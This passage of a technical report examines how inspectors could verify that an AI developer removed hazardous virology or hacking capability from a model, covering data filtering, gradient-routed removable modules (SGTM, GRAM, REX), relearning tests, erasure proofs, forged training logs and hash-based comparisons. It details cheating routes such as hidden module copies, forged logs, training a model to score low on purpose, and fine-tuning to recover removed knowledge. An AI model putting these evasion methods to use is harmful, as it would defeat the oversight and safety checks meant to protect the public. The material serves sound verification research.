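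The illustrative clause requires the retained model to score no higher than the reference model. Two models that both guess will rarely tie, so a strict reading would fail an honest company about half the time. On 1,273 questions, the 95% margin for the difference between two scores is about 3.4 points near chance and 3.9 points near 50%. A workable rule would instead give both models the same training, test them after 100, 1,000 and 10,000 steps, and allow a gap of four points. If the retained model reached 55% after 100 steps while the reference model was still at 30%, inspectors could be confident that the company had hidden much of the virology instead of removing it.

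## Experiments with models built or rebuilt so that a part can be cut out

Unlearning begins after hazardous knowledge has spread through a model's weights. Developers have more control during training, when they can filter the data or confine what the model learns from hazardous texts to a module that they can delete later. In October 2026, Jin and colleagues described a way to build such a module into an already trained model.

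### Filtering the data first

Filtering is the usual standard for judging other removal methods. O'Brien and colleagues trained each of their filtered models on 550 billion tokens and compared them with a model trained on unfiltered text.

Their filter had two stages. The first searched each training document for telltale terms, which a language model had extracted from 24,453 documents on hazardous biology. Documents with two or more of these terms went to a small classifier, trained on expert-labelled examples to tell hazardous from ordinary biology. More than 90% of documents contained too few terms to need the second check, so filtering took less than 1% of the compute used for training. In the strictest version, the researchers skipped the classifier and removed every document with two or more terms, about 8% of the pretraining collection.

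The filtered models showed no loss of ability outside biology. On the fill-in-the-gap version of WMDP, they did no better than chance. Fine-tuning them on encyclopaedia text did not change their biology scores, but the same fine-tuning quickly undid representation rerouting, the unlearning method that Che and colleagues broke with a few training steps.

The filtered models resisted 10,000 steps of deliberate retraining, which took around 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 chips. The earlier estimate of 13 minutes on 16 chips assumed a much higher speed per chip. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that this is not much training, since anyone who can run 100 steps can probably run thousands more. They suspect that an attacker would find it harder to get good texts than to do the training, because the WMDP questions and datasets cost over $200,000 to make. But a state that had just given up a virology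 model would already know which texts to use.

O'Brien and colleagues tested how well the filtered models could use documents supplied in the prompt. They generated 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers and asked each one with and without the abstract. The models did well when given the abstract. Adding representation rerouting made them fail even with the abstract, but no combination of defences stopped an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the documents. The researchers point out that a person with the documents could read them without a model's help, so the extra danger may be small. This argument is convincing when a single abstract answers the question, but less convincing when a task draws on fifty papers.

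Filtering has two practical drawbacks for an agreement. The developer must decide what to exclude before it pays for pretraining, and the resulting model has no separate part that an inspector could watch someone destroy.

### Gradient routing

In ordinary training, the model predicts a piece of text, and the training program then works backwards through the layers to calculate a gradient for every weight. The gradient shows how a small change in that weight would change the prediction error. The program moves each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error, so any text can alter any weight. Gradient routing multiplies the gradient by a mask that depends on the text's label. In its simplest form:

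> new weight = old weight − step size × mask × gradient

A mask of 1 lets the weight learn from the text, and a mask of 0 prevents it. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, introduced the technique, and later versions follow roughly the same steps:

1. Before training, the developer sets aside some of the weights as a module.
2. When a text has a hazardous label, the whole model makes the prediction, but only the module learns from it.
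3. When a text has a general label, the rest of the model learns. Some versions switch the module off at this point, so that the rest learns to work without it.
4. After training, the developer deletes the module and may briefly train the rest to repair any damage.

In an early demonstration, Cloud and colleagues trained a small network to compress pictures of handwritten digits into 32 numbers. They routed the digits 0 to 4 into the first half of these numbers and 5 to 9 into the second half. A decoder that received only the second half could redraw 5 to 9, but produced nearly the same image for every digit from 0 to 4.

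The argument for gradient routing over filtering the data with the same labels is that labels always miss something. In a language model with 303 million weights, Cloud and colleagues routed a single word, "California", to one position in the model's internal signal. Related words such as "Oregon" and "Sacramento" became associated with the same position, although the researchers had not routed them. They call this effect absorption. If it works for virology, what the model learned from a hazardous paper that the labels missed would still end up mainly in the virology module, rather than spread through the whole model as it would with filtering.

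### SGTM and imperfect labels

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) tested a version of this idea called Selective Gradient Masking (SGTM) in *Beyond Data Filtering*. They note that, at one setting, the hazardous biology classifier built by O'Brien and colleagues catches 98% of hazardous documents, but only 44% of the documents it flags are hazardous. A developer therefore has to choose between discarding useful text and letting some dangerous text through.

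SGTM reserves a few weights in every layer for the hazardous subject. Labelled hazardous text updates only these weights, and labelled general text passes through the model with them switched off. Text with an uncertain label can update all the weights. In the first experiment, the researchers trained models of up to 64 million weights on children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the "hazardous" subject. When they left 20% of the Spanish text unlabelled, about 144 million tokens, the model without its reserved weights was as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on just under a million tokens of it. In effect, less than 1% of the unlabelled material had leaked into the retained weights. The leakage fell as the models grew, at least over this small range.

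In the second, more realistic experiment, the team trained a model with 254 million weights on English Wikipedia and tried to remove biology, using Wikipedia's own automatic topic labels. They trained one comparison model without the biology articles, and another without those on biology, medicine, chemistry and the environment. After the researchers deleted the SGTM module, the model predicted biology text worse than either filtered model. It also kept more knowledge of the neighbouring subjects than the strictly filtered model. The method slowed the learning of general material by 5% to 6%.

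They then retrained each model on biology until it matched one that had learned from everything.

| Method | Steps to full recovery | Biology tokens used |
|---|---|---|
| RMU | 50 | 13 million |
| Filtering out biology | 325 | 85 million |
| Filtering out biology and neighbouring subjects | 350 | 92 million |
| SGTM | 350 | 92 million |

Biology made up 3.7% of the 3.7 billion training tokens, or about 137 million. Recovering it after SGTM therefore took roughly two-thirds as much biology text as the model had originally seen, compared with about a tenth after RMU. This is good evidence that SGTM removed the biology instead of hiding it. But the models were tiny, and the researchers measured only how well they predicted text, because models of this size are too weak for meaningful results on WMDP. Part of the resistance to retraining may also come from SGTM's slightly weaker general knowledge.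 In the later stages of retraining, the SGTM model behaved much like a model trained on data with only biology filtered out, when that model's training was stopped early at the same level of general knowledge.

### GRAM and several removable subjects

Roland and colleagues extended the approach to several subjects at once with gradient-routed auxiliary modules (GRAM). Each layer has a large core block that is always active and a small block for each special subject, and the layer adds up the results of the active blocks:

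> output = core(input) + m₁ × module₁(input) + m₂ × module₂(input) + …

Each m is 1 if the owner has switched that module on and 0 otherwise. Unlike a mixture of experts, GRAM has no router.

In the main experiment, they trained models with 800 million weights on general text and four special subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp, an uncommon programming language that stood in for specialised code. Each module had about 49 million weights. They measured performance by a "compute ratio", the fraction of its training an ordinary model had completed when it predicted the subject equally well. A ratio of 0.5 means the model does as well as the ordinary one did halfway through training.

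With its modules deleted, a GRAM model performed about as poorly on the removed subjects as a model trained on filtered data. It was also about as resistant to retraining on half a million tokens, which undid most of the effect of a conventional unlearning method. When the researchers withheld half the labels, GRAM's average ratio on removed subjects was 0.60, compared with 0.85 for filtering, where the unlabelled hazardous text had been used to train the whole model.

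The ratio is a crude measure of how much a model knows about a topic. In a smaller test on children's stories, a filtered model that had never seen stories about deadlines still had a ratio of 0.65 on them, because predicting such a story mostly requires ordinary English. A ratio of 0.60 therefore doesn't mean that the model kept 60% of its knowledge of dangerous virology.

The developer could produce five versions of the model (one with no special subject and four with one each) from a single training run, with a fifth of the compute that filtering would need. Under an agreement, however, the developer needs to keep only one model, and a single filtered run takes about as much compute as a GRAM run. GRAM would still let a company train a model on virology today and comply with a later ban by deleting a module, without repeating pretraining.

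The researchers also trained models at seven sizes from 50 million to 5 billion weights. As the models grew, those without a virology module fell further behind ordinary models of the same size. Retraining also recovered less, partly because the retraining budget stayed at half a million tokens while the original training data grew. However, Roland and colleagues note in their summary of the work that the larger models were still better at the removed subjects in absolute terms. This matters if an agreement forbids a certain level of skill, because a sufficiently large model might reach that level even with its virology module deleted.

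GRAM's core also gets some hazardous training. In the main experiment, the core learned from each batch of special text with a probability of one half, which helps the modules perform well but lets some virology into the weights that the owner keeps. A developer can avoid this more simply by training a base model on filtered data, freezing it, and then training a small add-on called a LoRA adapter on the hazardous texts. Roland and colleagues found that such adapters matched GRAM in their main setting, although GRAM did better when labels were missing or when several subjects were active together. For an agreement about one subject, the adapter seems better because the company can commit to the finished base model before any hazardous text reaches it.

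Neither design has much of a track record in products. The experiments covered only pretraining, so nobody knows whether the later training that turns a model into an assistant would preserve the separation. Anthropic had not applied GRAM to its production models when the summary appeared in July 2026.

### REX and models that already exist

SGTM and GRAM do not help a company that trained its model in the usual way. Jin and colleagues designed REX (Relocating into Removable Experts) for this case, and it works on mixtures of experts. The main test model, Qwen3.5, has 40 layers with 256 experts each. For each token, a layer uses eight of these experts and one shared expert.

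1. **Expansion.** The researchers count how often the router picks each expert on hazardous text and on general text. In each layer, they copy the eight experts with the largest difference between the two. The copies form the new module. They also weaken the originals, on Qwen3.5 by multiplying their output by 0.5 for biology.
2. **Masking.** During further training, hazardous text can update only the copies and the routers. General text can update only the original experts and the routers, and the copies are unavailable to it. The original experts get no more practice on hazardous material and gradually lose some of it.
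3. **Routing losses.** Two penalties train the router to keep the traffic apart. For Qwen3.5, one applies if the copies get less than 75% of the router's weighting on hazardous text or more than 2% on general text. The other applies if a copy comes close to being selected for general text.
4. **Excision.** The researchers delete the copies and the router's entries for them.
5. **Clean-up.** They apply a light version of RMU to the experts that remain.

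In the biology run on Qwen3.5, the copied experts had a learning rate of zero, so the module held only knowledge already in the original experts. The separation came from changing the router and letting the original experts fade.

The procedure takes little compute. Moving the biology took about 273 million tokens, which is at most 6 × 10^19 FLOP, assuming all 35 billion of the model's weights were used for every token. That is far below the 10^22 FLOP at which the MIRI draft requires a report.

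The original Qwen3.5 scored 83.2% on the biology part of WMDP, 58.2 points above the 25% expected from guessing. The share of this above-chance performance that each version had is its score minus 25, divided by 58.2.

| Version of Qwen3.5 | Score | Share of original above-chance score |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 83.2% | 100% |
| REX, after excision only | 62.9% | 65% |
| REX, after excision and clean-up | 32.4% | 13% |
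| The same model with the module put back | 80.8% | 96% |
| REX, fine-tuned with the module attached, then excised | 42.8% | 31% |
| REX, fine-tuned after excision and clean-up | 63.0% | 65% |
| RMU, the best conventional method | 44.1% | 33% |
| RMU, after fine-tuning | 78.3% | 92% |

Jin and colleagues found that 250 million tokens of ordinary fine-tuning raised REX's share only from 13% to 31%, but raised RMU's from 33% to 92%. REX's clear improvement over RMU depends on the order of the steps. The researchers put the module back before fine-tuning so that it would absorb any hazardous learning, then deleted it again at the end.

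A company that had destroyed its module could not do this. Its later updates would resemble the run in which the researchers fine-tuned the model after excision, where the share rose to 65%. The share was 68% for Intern-S2 and 57% for Gemma 4, the other two test models. An agreement could reduce the problem by letting the company finish its current round of fine-tuning before it excises and destroys the module, but every later update would still carry the risk.

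Excision alone left 65% of the above-chance score in place, and RMU had to remove most of what remained. The deleted experts did contribute to the score, though. On Intern-S2, deleting only the module lowered the biology score from 79.4% to 64.3%, while deleting the same number of randomly chosen original experts left it at about 79%.

The company would lose some benign knowledge too. On the ten biology and health subjects of a general knowledge exam, Qwen3.5's score fell from 86.9% to 66.9%, and later fine-tuning raised it only to 72.8%. Its score on all other subjects fell by less than three points. A company that sells to hospitals would notice the loss, though one that translates contracts might not.

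Jin and colleagues report no test of deliberate retraining on hazardous material. They even removed life-science texts from the fine-tuning data. If harmless text could take a model with its module removed from 13% back to 65%, hazardous text would probably take it at least as far. REX has therefore shown some resistance to accidental recovery but none yet to a determined owner. The methods that researchers have attacked deliberately were tested on much smaller models:

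| Method | Largest model | When the developer must act | Deliberate retraining on the removed subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering (O'Brien and colleagues) | 6.9 billion weights | Before pretraining | 300 million tokens |
| SGTM | 254 million | Before pretraining | 92 million tokens, enough for full recovery |
| GRAM | 5 billion | Before pretraining | About 0.5 million tokens |
| REX | At least 35 billion | After pretraining | None reported |

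### What an inspector could do with a removable module

A module is a specific object that can be destroyed, which makes it easier to check the first claim, that the declared item is gone. The inspector could measure the retained model's virology score, attach the declared module and measure again. On Qwen3.5, the score would rise from about 32% to 81%, which a file of random numbers could not achieve. The company would then detach the module and destroy it while the inspector watched. The inspector could also delete some randomly chosen experts instead of the module and confirm that this made little difference.

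This procedure would confirm that the module is genuine, but not that the retained model is free of dangerous knowledge. A company could copy a model's virology knowledge into a module while leaving most of it in the original weights, which is roughly the state of Qwen3.5 after excision alone. The retained model would still need a relearning test.

A cheater with a hidden copy of the module would get the same jump from 32% to 81%. Jin and colleagues achieved it without any further training, even though they had changed the retained weights with RMU after taking the module out. Similarly, in GRAM, turning a module's strength up from zero to one restores performance on its subject to the level of an ordinary model. A module is also easier to hide than a whole model because it is much smaller.

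A hidden module might stop working if the retained model changed enough, but none of these experiments tested that over months of separate updates. Inspectors could test it before the destruction by heavily fine-tuning a copy of the retained model, attaching the module and measuring how much of the capability returned. If the score still jumped to 81%, a hidden module would remain a threat through many product updates, and the agreement would need stronger measures against hidden copies.

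The company would have a commercial reason to keep the module. SGTM, GRAM and REX were all meant to let a developer offer the full model to trusted users, such as vaccine researchers, and a reduced one to everybody else. If an agreement required the module's destruction, the company could offer only the reduced model. Joint custody would be easier to arrange for a module than for a whole model, because only the virology module would need guarding and the company could run the rest of the model freely.

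A destruction order would also have to cover earlier versions of the whole model. With REX, those include the original, the expanded model before excision, and the full model after fine-tuning.

### Facts and skills

All these results concern knowledge that mostly comes from recognisable texts. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that this is why filtering works for hazardous biology. They contrast it with experiments on toxic language, in which models trained on filtered data were sometimes easier to prompt into toxic output than models trained on unfiltered data. They hypothesise that filtering can remove precise facts found in a small share of documents, but not general tendencies that need no special knowledge.

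Hacking falls between the two. It uses facts, such as which version of a program has a certain flaw. It also uses abilities the model learns from ordinary programming, including reading unfamiliar code, finding mistakes and trying again after a failure. A company that wants a good programming assistant will want to keep all of these abilities.

The experiments offer little direct evidence about such skills. Roland and colleagues trained GRAM's cybersecurity module on research papers and measured how well the model predicted similar papers, not whether it could break into computer systems. Their Lisp module is closer to a practical skill, but Lisp is easy to label because it looks quite different from most other code. Labelling cybersecurity code is harder, because a program that tests a server's defences can be identical to one that attacks it.

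REX cut Qwen3.5's score on the cybersecurity part of WMDP from 57.6% to 28.2%. The score was 27.3% after fine-tuning with the module attached and a second excision, but it rose to 35.9% when the researchers fine-tuned the model without the module. These scores come from multiple-choice questions, and Jin and colleagues tested neither practical hacking nor programming. The model's score on four computer-science subjects also fell, from 81.8% to 58.5%, which suggests that REX removed a good deal of benign knowledge.

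Results from the other models are further reason for doubt. On Gemma 4, excision alone lowered the cybersecurity score by only 1.5 points, so the new experts held little that the rest of the model lacked. After the clean-up, Gemma's score on school mathematics problems dropped from 71.4% to 53.6%. Fine-tuning later raised it to 69.9%, and the other two models lost only about three points. The drop may have been a side effect of a rough clean-up, but it would also be expected if the removal had disturbed general reasoning.

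Cloud and colleagues separated two behaviours in a toy example. They trained an agent to walk to two kinds of squares on a grid, marked "diamond" and "ghost", and routed the learning for each into its own module. Deleting the ghost module steered the agent towards the diamonds, even when only 1% of the training data had labels. The agent could still walk, so this removed something more like a goal than an ability. Deleting a hacking module might similarly make a model less inclined to attack a computer but leave it almost as able to do so.

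Inspectors could test this by giving the retained model two sets of tasks, one on breaking into test computers and one on ordinary programming. They would supply relevant manuals for both, so that missing facts mattered less. If the developer could lower the hacking results only by lowering the programming results too, excision would not suit that capability. This problem seems fairly likely with hacking, and less likely with the specialised facts of virology. Where it arises, the agreement would have to limit how the owner uses the model, or how capable the whole model may be.

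## What can be proved about deletion

A relearning test is an experiment, so a better tester might still find something the last one missed. Cryptographers and computer scientists have proved results about deletion that hold against any method of cheating if certain assumptions are true. These results concern the contents of a storage device, the steps of a training procedure, or whether two files are equal, but none directly concerns what a model can do.

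### Erasing a device

The virology company wants to reuse its hardware, so it won't shred its drives in front of the inspector. The inspector instead needs to know that the old weights are gone from machines that still work. Ordinary deletion software is little help because it reports only success or failure, and the user has to trust the report (Hao, Clarke and Zorzo, 2014, *Deleting Secret Data with Public Verifiability*).

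A proof of secure erasure avoids the need for trust by filling the device with something else. Perito and Tsudik (2010), in *Secure Code Update for Embedded Devices via Proofs of Secure Erasure*, designed the first one for small wireless sensors:

1. The inspector generates random data exactly as large as the device's writable memory.
2. The device stores the data, overwriting everything it held.
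3. The inspector reads all the data back and compares it with the original.

Random data cannot be compressed, so a device that returns all of it must have used its whole memory to store it, which leaves no room for the old contents.

A server with 8 terabytes of storage that accepts data at 10 gigabytes a second takes 8,000 ÷ 10 = 800 seconds to fill, a little over 13 minutes. Reading everything back at the same speed takes another 800 seconds. A single 8-terabyte hard disk that reads and writes at 0.25 gigabytes a second would need almost nine hours for each step.

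The inspector can shorten the second half by asking for a checksum, a short number calculated from all the data. The device could calculate an ordinary checksum as the data arrived, without storing it. Perito and Tsudik therefore use a checksum that requires a key, and take the key from the last few bits of the random data. The device has to store the data because it cannot start calculating until all of it has arrived.

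Spot checks are even cheaper. If a fraction f of the random data is missing and the inspector asks for t randomly chosen blocks, the chance of catching the device is:

> 1 − (1 − f)^t

In an example by Perito and Tsudik, 1% of the blocks are missing and the inspector checks 512 blocks. The formula gives about a 99.4% chance of detecting the loss (they print 99.94%, apparently by mistake). A hidden 1-terabyte model would take up 12.5% of the 8-terabyte server, and 100 random checks would miss it less than once in 600,000 attempts. A 10-gigabyte virology module would be harder to find, but about 5,500 checks would detect it 99.9% of the time.

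Sending 8 terabytes to each of several thousand servers would be slow. *One-Time Computable Self-erasing Functions* (Dziembowski, Kazana and Wichs, 2011) reduces the amount of data sent by using functions that have a short description but need a large amount of memory to compute. The inspector sends the description, and a device that has reserved space for an old file cannot finish the calculation. The proof treats the hash function, which turns data into a short fingerprint, as if its outputs were perfectly random. Such guarantees can be weak in practice. *Software-Based Memory Erasure with relaxed isolation requirements* (Bursuc, Mauw and colleagues, 2024) reports that the security proof for another protocol in this family covers the erasure of only 1/32 of the memory, which would be 250 gigabytes on the 8-terabyte server.

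### What an erasure proof assumes

The inspector must know how much memory the device really has. Perito and Tsudik assume that nobody has modified the hardware, and note that no software test could work without this assumption. It is a serious assumption for modern storage, because flash drives normally contain spare memory that the computer cannot address. If an 8-terabyte drive had 7% extra, the hidden part could hold 560 gigabytes, too little for the whole model but more than enough for a module. A state could also build a drive with far more spare memory than its label shows.

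The device must also get no outside help. If a second machine can store the random data and supply the answers, the first can keep its old contents and still pass. Earlier protocols dealt with this by isolating the device, for example inside a metal cage that blocks radio signals. Bursuc and colleagues instead time each answer, because a distant helper cannot reply soon enough. This works less well in a data centre, where unplugging the network cables would be simpler. If a drive normally takes 100 microseconds to answer, a light signal could reach a helper 15 kilometres away and return in the same time.

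Bursuc and colleagues also distinguish these proofs from forensic wiping. A proof shows that the device is using its memory for new data, but a laboratory might still be able to recover traces of the old data from the physical material.

When these assumptions hold, the proof supports the first of the inspector's four claims, that the declared item is gone, but only for one device, and only if the inspector has already matched the file on it to the company's commitment. The proof provides no evidence about other devices, because a server fills with random data in the same way whether or not someone copied the model to a portable drive the day before. Within one data centre, the company could also move a copy from server to server ahead of the inspector. To prevent this, the inspector would have to fill all the servers in one session, or keep each filled server disconnected until the last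 one was done.

If the company had only ever stored the model in encrypted form, destroying the only key would make every backup useless, including any the company had forgotten. Hao and colleagues built a smart-card prototype that lets a user check whether a security chip encrypted the data and deleted the key. But running the model requires decrypting the weights, and anyone who had copied the decrypted weights would not need the key.

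### Quantum proofs of erasure

Quantum physics allows a stronger kind of proof because nobody can make a perfect copy of an unknown quantum state. In a typical protocol, the sender encrypts a file using many particles, preparing each one at random in one of two incompatible ways. Particles prepared in the first way carry information needed for decryption, and the others serve as checks. To prove deletion, the holder measures every particle in the way that matches the check particles' preparation and reports the results, and the sender compares the check particles' results with the expected values. The same measurement destroys the information in the other particles, so a holder who passes can no longer read the file, even if the key leaks later.

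This would add nothing for the weights of an existing model. They are ordinary bits, which the company could copy before anyone encoded them in particles. Running the model also requires ordinary bits, so anyone who had run it could have kept a copy.

The protocols could help with a file that someone stores but never opens. Suppose a contractor received a backup of the virology model only in quantum-encrypted form. The contractor could later prove that it had given up any chance of reading the backup. That would rule out one possible undeclared copy and slightly support the second claim, that none remain. The contractor would need equipment that preserved the quantum states for months or years, which is far beyond ordinary data storage.

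### Whether weights show which data produced them

An agreement could define a forbidden model by the data it learned from, as the FTC's deletion orders did. The inspector would then want proof that the retained model had not learned from the hazardous texts. *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (Thudi, Jia and colleagues, 2021) argues that the final weights cannot prove this, because training on different data can produce the same weights.

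Their argument relies on each training step moving the weights according to the average gradient of a small batch of texts. In a toy model with one weight, two texts with gradients of 2 and 6 move the weight to the same place as two texts with gradients of 3 and 5, because both pairs average 4. The company could therefore replace each batch in its training log that contained a hazardous text with a harmless batch that has almost the same average. Thudi and colleagues call this forging. The edited log would describe a plausible training run without the hazardous texts, even though the company had not changed the weights.

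Thudi and colleagues conclude that it makes no sense to define unlearning as producing weights close to those of a model that never saw the data, since an unchanged model might already meet that definition. They also conclude that an ordinary training log cannot prove deletion. Auditors can check only the procedure that the company ran, and this requires outside scrutiny.

They also prove that forging becomes almost certain to succeed as batches grow without limit, if the original and substitute data are random samples from the same source. This assumption is reasonable when one person asks a company to delete one photo from millions of similar ones. It fits the virology case poorly, because the remaining texts are about other subjects. A batch of contracts and recipes would have to change billions of weights in the same direction as a virology paper, and the model would then learn virology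 from that batch.

Baluta and colleagues (2023), in *Unforgeability in Stochastic Gradient Descent*, replied that exact forgery is often provably impossible. They gave conditions that an inspector can check at a particular training step. If the conditions hold, no other batch could have produced exactly the same weights. The conditions held at every step they sampled, including steps that the earlier method had classed as forgeable.

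The two groups disagree partly because Thudi and colleagues' definition allows a small error at each step, while Baluta and colleagues' allows none. A small tolerance is hard to avoid in practice. Computers round numbers as they add them, and different chips may add them in a different order, so an honest repeat of a training step can give slightly different weights. *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* (Suliman, Halimi and colleagues, 2024) considers the zero-error rule realistic only when the inspector has the original hardware and software.

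Suliman and colleagues measured the rounding differences that arise without forgery and compared them with the errors left by known forging methods. The forgeries' errors were often several orders of magnitude larger, so an inspector who set the tolerance at the level of ordinary rounding would catch them. The researchers suspect that finding an exact forgery made of valid data may be computationally infeasible, but they have not proved it.

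*The Measure of Deception* (2025) supports this view with a bound on how rare suitable substitutes are. As the tolerance ε shrinks, the bound on the set of data points that work shrinks in proportion to ε^((d − r)/2), where d is the number of dimensions in the data and r is a smaller number that depends on the model and data. If d − r were 100, a tolerance ten times stricter would shrink the bound by a factor of 10^50. Random search would then be hopeless, but the paper makes an exception for data engineered to deceive, which a state might well produce.

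A complete log is therefore fairly good evidence against the forging methods known today, if the inspector reruns enough of it. If the company forged 100 steps and the inspector reran a random 1% of the log, the company would still have about a 37% chance of avoiding detection. The inspector still can't determine the weights' history from the weights alone.

Forging a log matters less when the duty is to remove a capability, because forgery does not change the weights and a relearning test can still detect virology knowledge left in them. Forgery is most dangerous under a rule based only on a model's origin, where an inspector might accept the log without ever testing the model.

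### Proving that the company ran the agreed procedure

Several groups have taken up the idea of checking the procedure. In *Verifiable and Provably Secure Machine Unlearning*, Eisenhofer, Riepel and colleagues (2022) use cryptographic proofs. Applied to the virology company, their protocol would work roughly as follows:

1. The company commits to its training data and its model, and proves that the agreed training program produced this model from this data.
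2. When it has to delete a text, it runs an agreed unlearning program and proves that it did so correctly, starting from the committed model.
3. It proves that the text is absent from the new dataset.
4. It supplies a similar proof for every later update, so that the text cannot return unnoticed.

The proofs are short, and checking one takes much less work than repeating the calculation. They rely on standard cryptographic assumptions, including that nobody can find two different files with the same fingerprint. Eisenhofer and colleagues tested the protocol on simple statistical models and small neural networks. Producing proofs of this kind for large models still takes a very large amount of computation.

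The protocol gives each training item its own identifier and does not try to detect an owner who re-adds a deleted item under a new identifier. The virology company could exploit this with a reworded copy of a hazardous paper, which would also have a different fingerprint. The company could also start training from weights that already contained expert virology and honestly prove every later step, so the inspector should help choose the random numbers that set the initial weights.

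The owner can exploit the choice of batches in a similar way. *zkUnlearner* (2025) proposes defences against two published forging attacks. In one, the owner chooses the training batches, which are supposed to be random. In the other, the owner replaces each deleted item with its closest neighbour from the same class.

*Proof of Unlearning* (Weng, Yao and colleagues, 2022) uses trusted hardware instead of purely cryptographic proofs. The developer splits the data into parts and trains a submodel on each, and the service combines the submodels' answers. To delete a text, the developer retrains only the submodels it affected, which earlier work found to be 2.45 to 4.63 times faster than retraining everything. A trusted execution environment signs a record of which data trained which submodel. The scheme does not address side-channel attacks, which could reveal the hardware's secret keys.

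If the virology papers were scattered across all the portions, the company would have to retrain every submodel. If it had put them all in one portion, it could retrain or delete only that portion's submodel, much like removing a module.

Weng and colleagues also consider a server that deletes the data from one model but keeps using another to answer customers. They call this forking, and add a second trusted environment to check that later answers come from the right model. This check would help the inspector confirm that the company had submitted the model it uses, which is part of the third claim. But it covers only answers given through the monitored service, so it would not detect the company running the original virology model privately in another building.

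### Replaying training without the deleted texts

An inspector could also check a deletion by repeating the calculation, which avoids complicated proofs. *Unlearning at Scale* (Abdullah X, 2025) describes a system that records which examples went into each training batch, along with the random numbers and the learning rate. To delete some examples, the developer returns to a checkpoint from before their first use and reruns the same plan, replacing them with blank placeholders that have no effect on the weights.

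The results matched those of a separate run bit for bit. On Pythia 2.8B, an open language model, all of the roughly 2.8 billion weights agreed after a random 5% of the examples were deleted. An inspector can therefore use the zero-error comparison that Baluta and colleagues had in mind, which would reject a forged batch that produced nearly the right weights.

The method has several limits:

- The developer must have recorded the necessary details during the original training, so it cannot be applied to most existing models.
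- The experiments used a single processor and fixed software, and they replayed further training of existing models rather than pretraining. Developers pretrain frontier models on many thousands of chips. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* describes a way to control differences between an auditor's processor and the trainer's, which could relax the hardware requirement.
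- Scattered deletions save almost nothing. If k texts are spread at random through training, the first appears on average 1/(k + 1) of the way through. For 1,000 virology papers, this is about 0.1%, so the company would have to repeat 99.9% of the work.

A developer that expected a ban could save all its hazardous texts for the last stage of training. If the ban came, it could go back to the checkpoint before that stage and repeat the stage without those texts.

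Exact replay also requires a precise definition of the model "trained without" the texts. Abdullah X found that removing the examples and closing the gaps gave different weights from replacing them with placeholders. Both procedures exclude the deleted texts, so an agreement that required an exact match would have to specify which one to use.

### Why a correct procedure can leave the capability in place

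A proof that the company ran a deletion procedure correctly does not show that the procedure removed all of a text's influence. For example, amnesiac unlearning, one of the methods in Eisenhofer and colleagues' tests, subtracts the weight changes that a deleted text caused directly. The text also influenced later changes, because training continued from the weights it had altered, and this indirect influence remains after the subtraction.

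A company could likewise prove that it had followed every step of RMU, but a little fine-tuning could still bring back much of the model's knowledge of virology.

Even exact retraining can leave hazardous knowledge in a model, because the dataset might contain a second copy of a hazardous paper under another title, or a review article that repeats its main points. Abdullah X treats whether the weights match and whether the behaviour has changed as separate questions, and does not use an exact match as evidence that the model has forgotten anything in particular.

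Proving that the company ran this program on this model and got that result verifies only one calculation. A proof that the resulting model cannot give expert help with a dangerous virus would have to cover every prompt, tool and round of further training that somebody might try. To get from the first to the second, someone would need to prove that the program removes the capability from any model it receives, and no such proof is known for general language models. The fourth claim, that nobody can regain the capability cheaply, is even harder to prove, since a model that never saw the hazardous texts can still learn them later.

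A proof of procedure is still useful alongside tests of the model. An inspector who sees a low virology score has to consider whether the company trained the model to fail on purpose. If the company can prove that it ran the agreed steps and nothing else, that becomes much less likely, and the low score is better evidence for the third claim, that the retained model lacks the capability.

### Comparing models block by block

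Excision is simple enough to allow a much more complete proof. If the company says it only deleted a module, the inspector can check this by comparing fingerprints, without seeing the weights. The proof relies only on the standard assumption about hash functions, also used by Eisenhofer and colleagues, that nobody can feasibly find two different inputs with the same output.

1. Before the excision, the company divides the declared model into numbered blocks and gives the inspector a fingerprint of each, with a list of the blocks that make up the virology module. In a mixture of experts, each block could contain one expert and the router's entry for it.
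2. The inspector confirms that the fingerprints belong to the working model, and that attaching and detaching the listed module changes the virology score.
3. After the excision, the company supplies the fingerprints of the retained model's blocks.
4. The inspector checks that every block outside the module has the same fingerprint as before, that the module's blocks are missing, and that there are no new ones.

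If a retained block has the same hash as the original block with the same number, then either the two blocks are identical or the company has found two different blocks with the same hash. For a good 256-bit hash function, finding such a pair would take about 2^128 (roughly 3 × 10^38) attempts. If every retained block matches, the inspector can therefore conclude that the retained model equals the declared model minus the module.

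The check requires very little data. Jin and colleagues added a removable module to Qwen3.5 by placing eight copied experts alongside the 256 originals in each of the model's 40 layers. That makes 10,560 expert blocks, 320 of them in the module. Fingerprints for all 10,560, at 32 bytes each, would take up about 338 kilobytes. The remaining weights and the program that runs the model need fingerprints too, because altered code could load a missing expert from somewhere else. The inspector also needs assurance, perhaps from trusted hardware or a zero-knowledge proof, that the company calculated the fingerprints from the weights it actually uses.

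This method suits designs that leave the rest of the model unchanged, such as a frozen base model with a virology adapter. It suits REX less well, because the clean-up after excision alters the remaining experts, and any altered block would no longer match. The company would have to prove the clean-up step separately or let inspectors repeat it on a secure machine. Ordinary fine-tuning would also break the match, so the comparison is valid only for the model as it was on the day of the excision.

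The match lets the inspector reuse earlier test results. If the declared model, with its module detached, failed the virology test and a thorough relearning test, those results also apply to the retained model because the weights are identical. But the match does not show that the remaining blocks are harmless. Qwen3.5 kept about 65% of its above-chance biology score after excision alone, and a block-by-block comparison would have confirmed that the excision was done correctly.

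Nor would the comparison expose a hidden copy of the module, since every fingerprint of the retained model would still match.

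## Showing compliance without revealing weights, designs or test questions

Matching fingerprints can confirm that two models are identical, but not what either model can do. To find that out, an inspector has to run the retained model and train it further. During this testing, the company wants to protect the model's weights, design and training methods, and the inspector wants to keep the test questions secret.

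Each side also has reason to distrust the other's computers. The company could copy the questions or fake the score if the test ran on its machines, and the inspector could keep the weights if it ran on the inspector's.

### Information barriers for warheads

Nuclear inspectors have worked on part of this problem since the 1990s. A state that dismantles a warhead wants to prove that it is genuine without showing how it works. One solution is an information barrier, which measures the warhead and shows the inspector only an agreed type of result, such as a green or red light.

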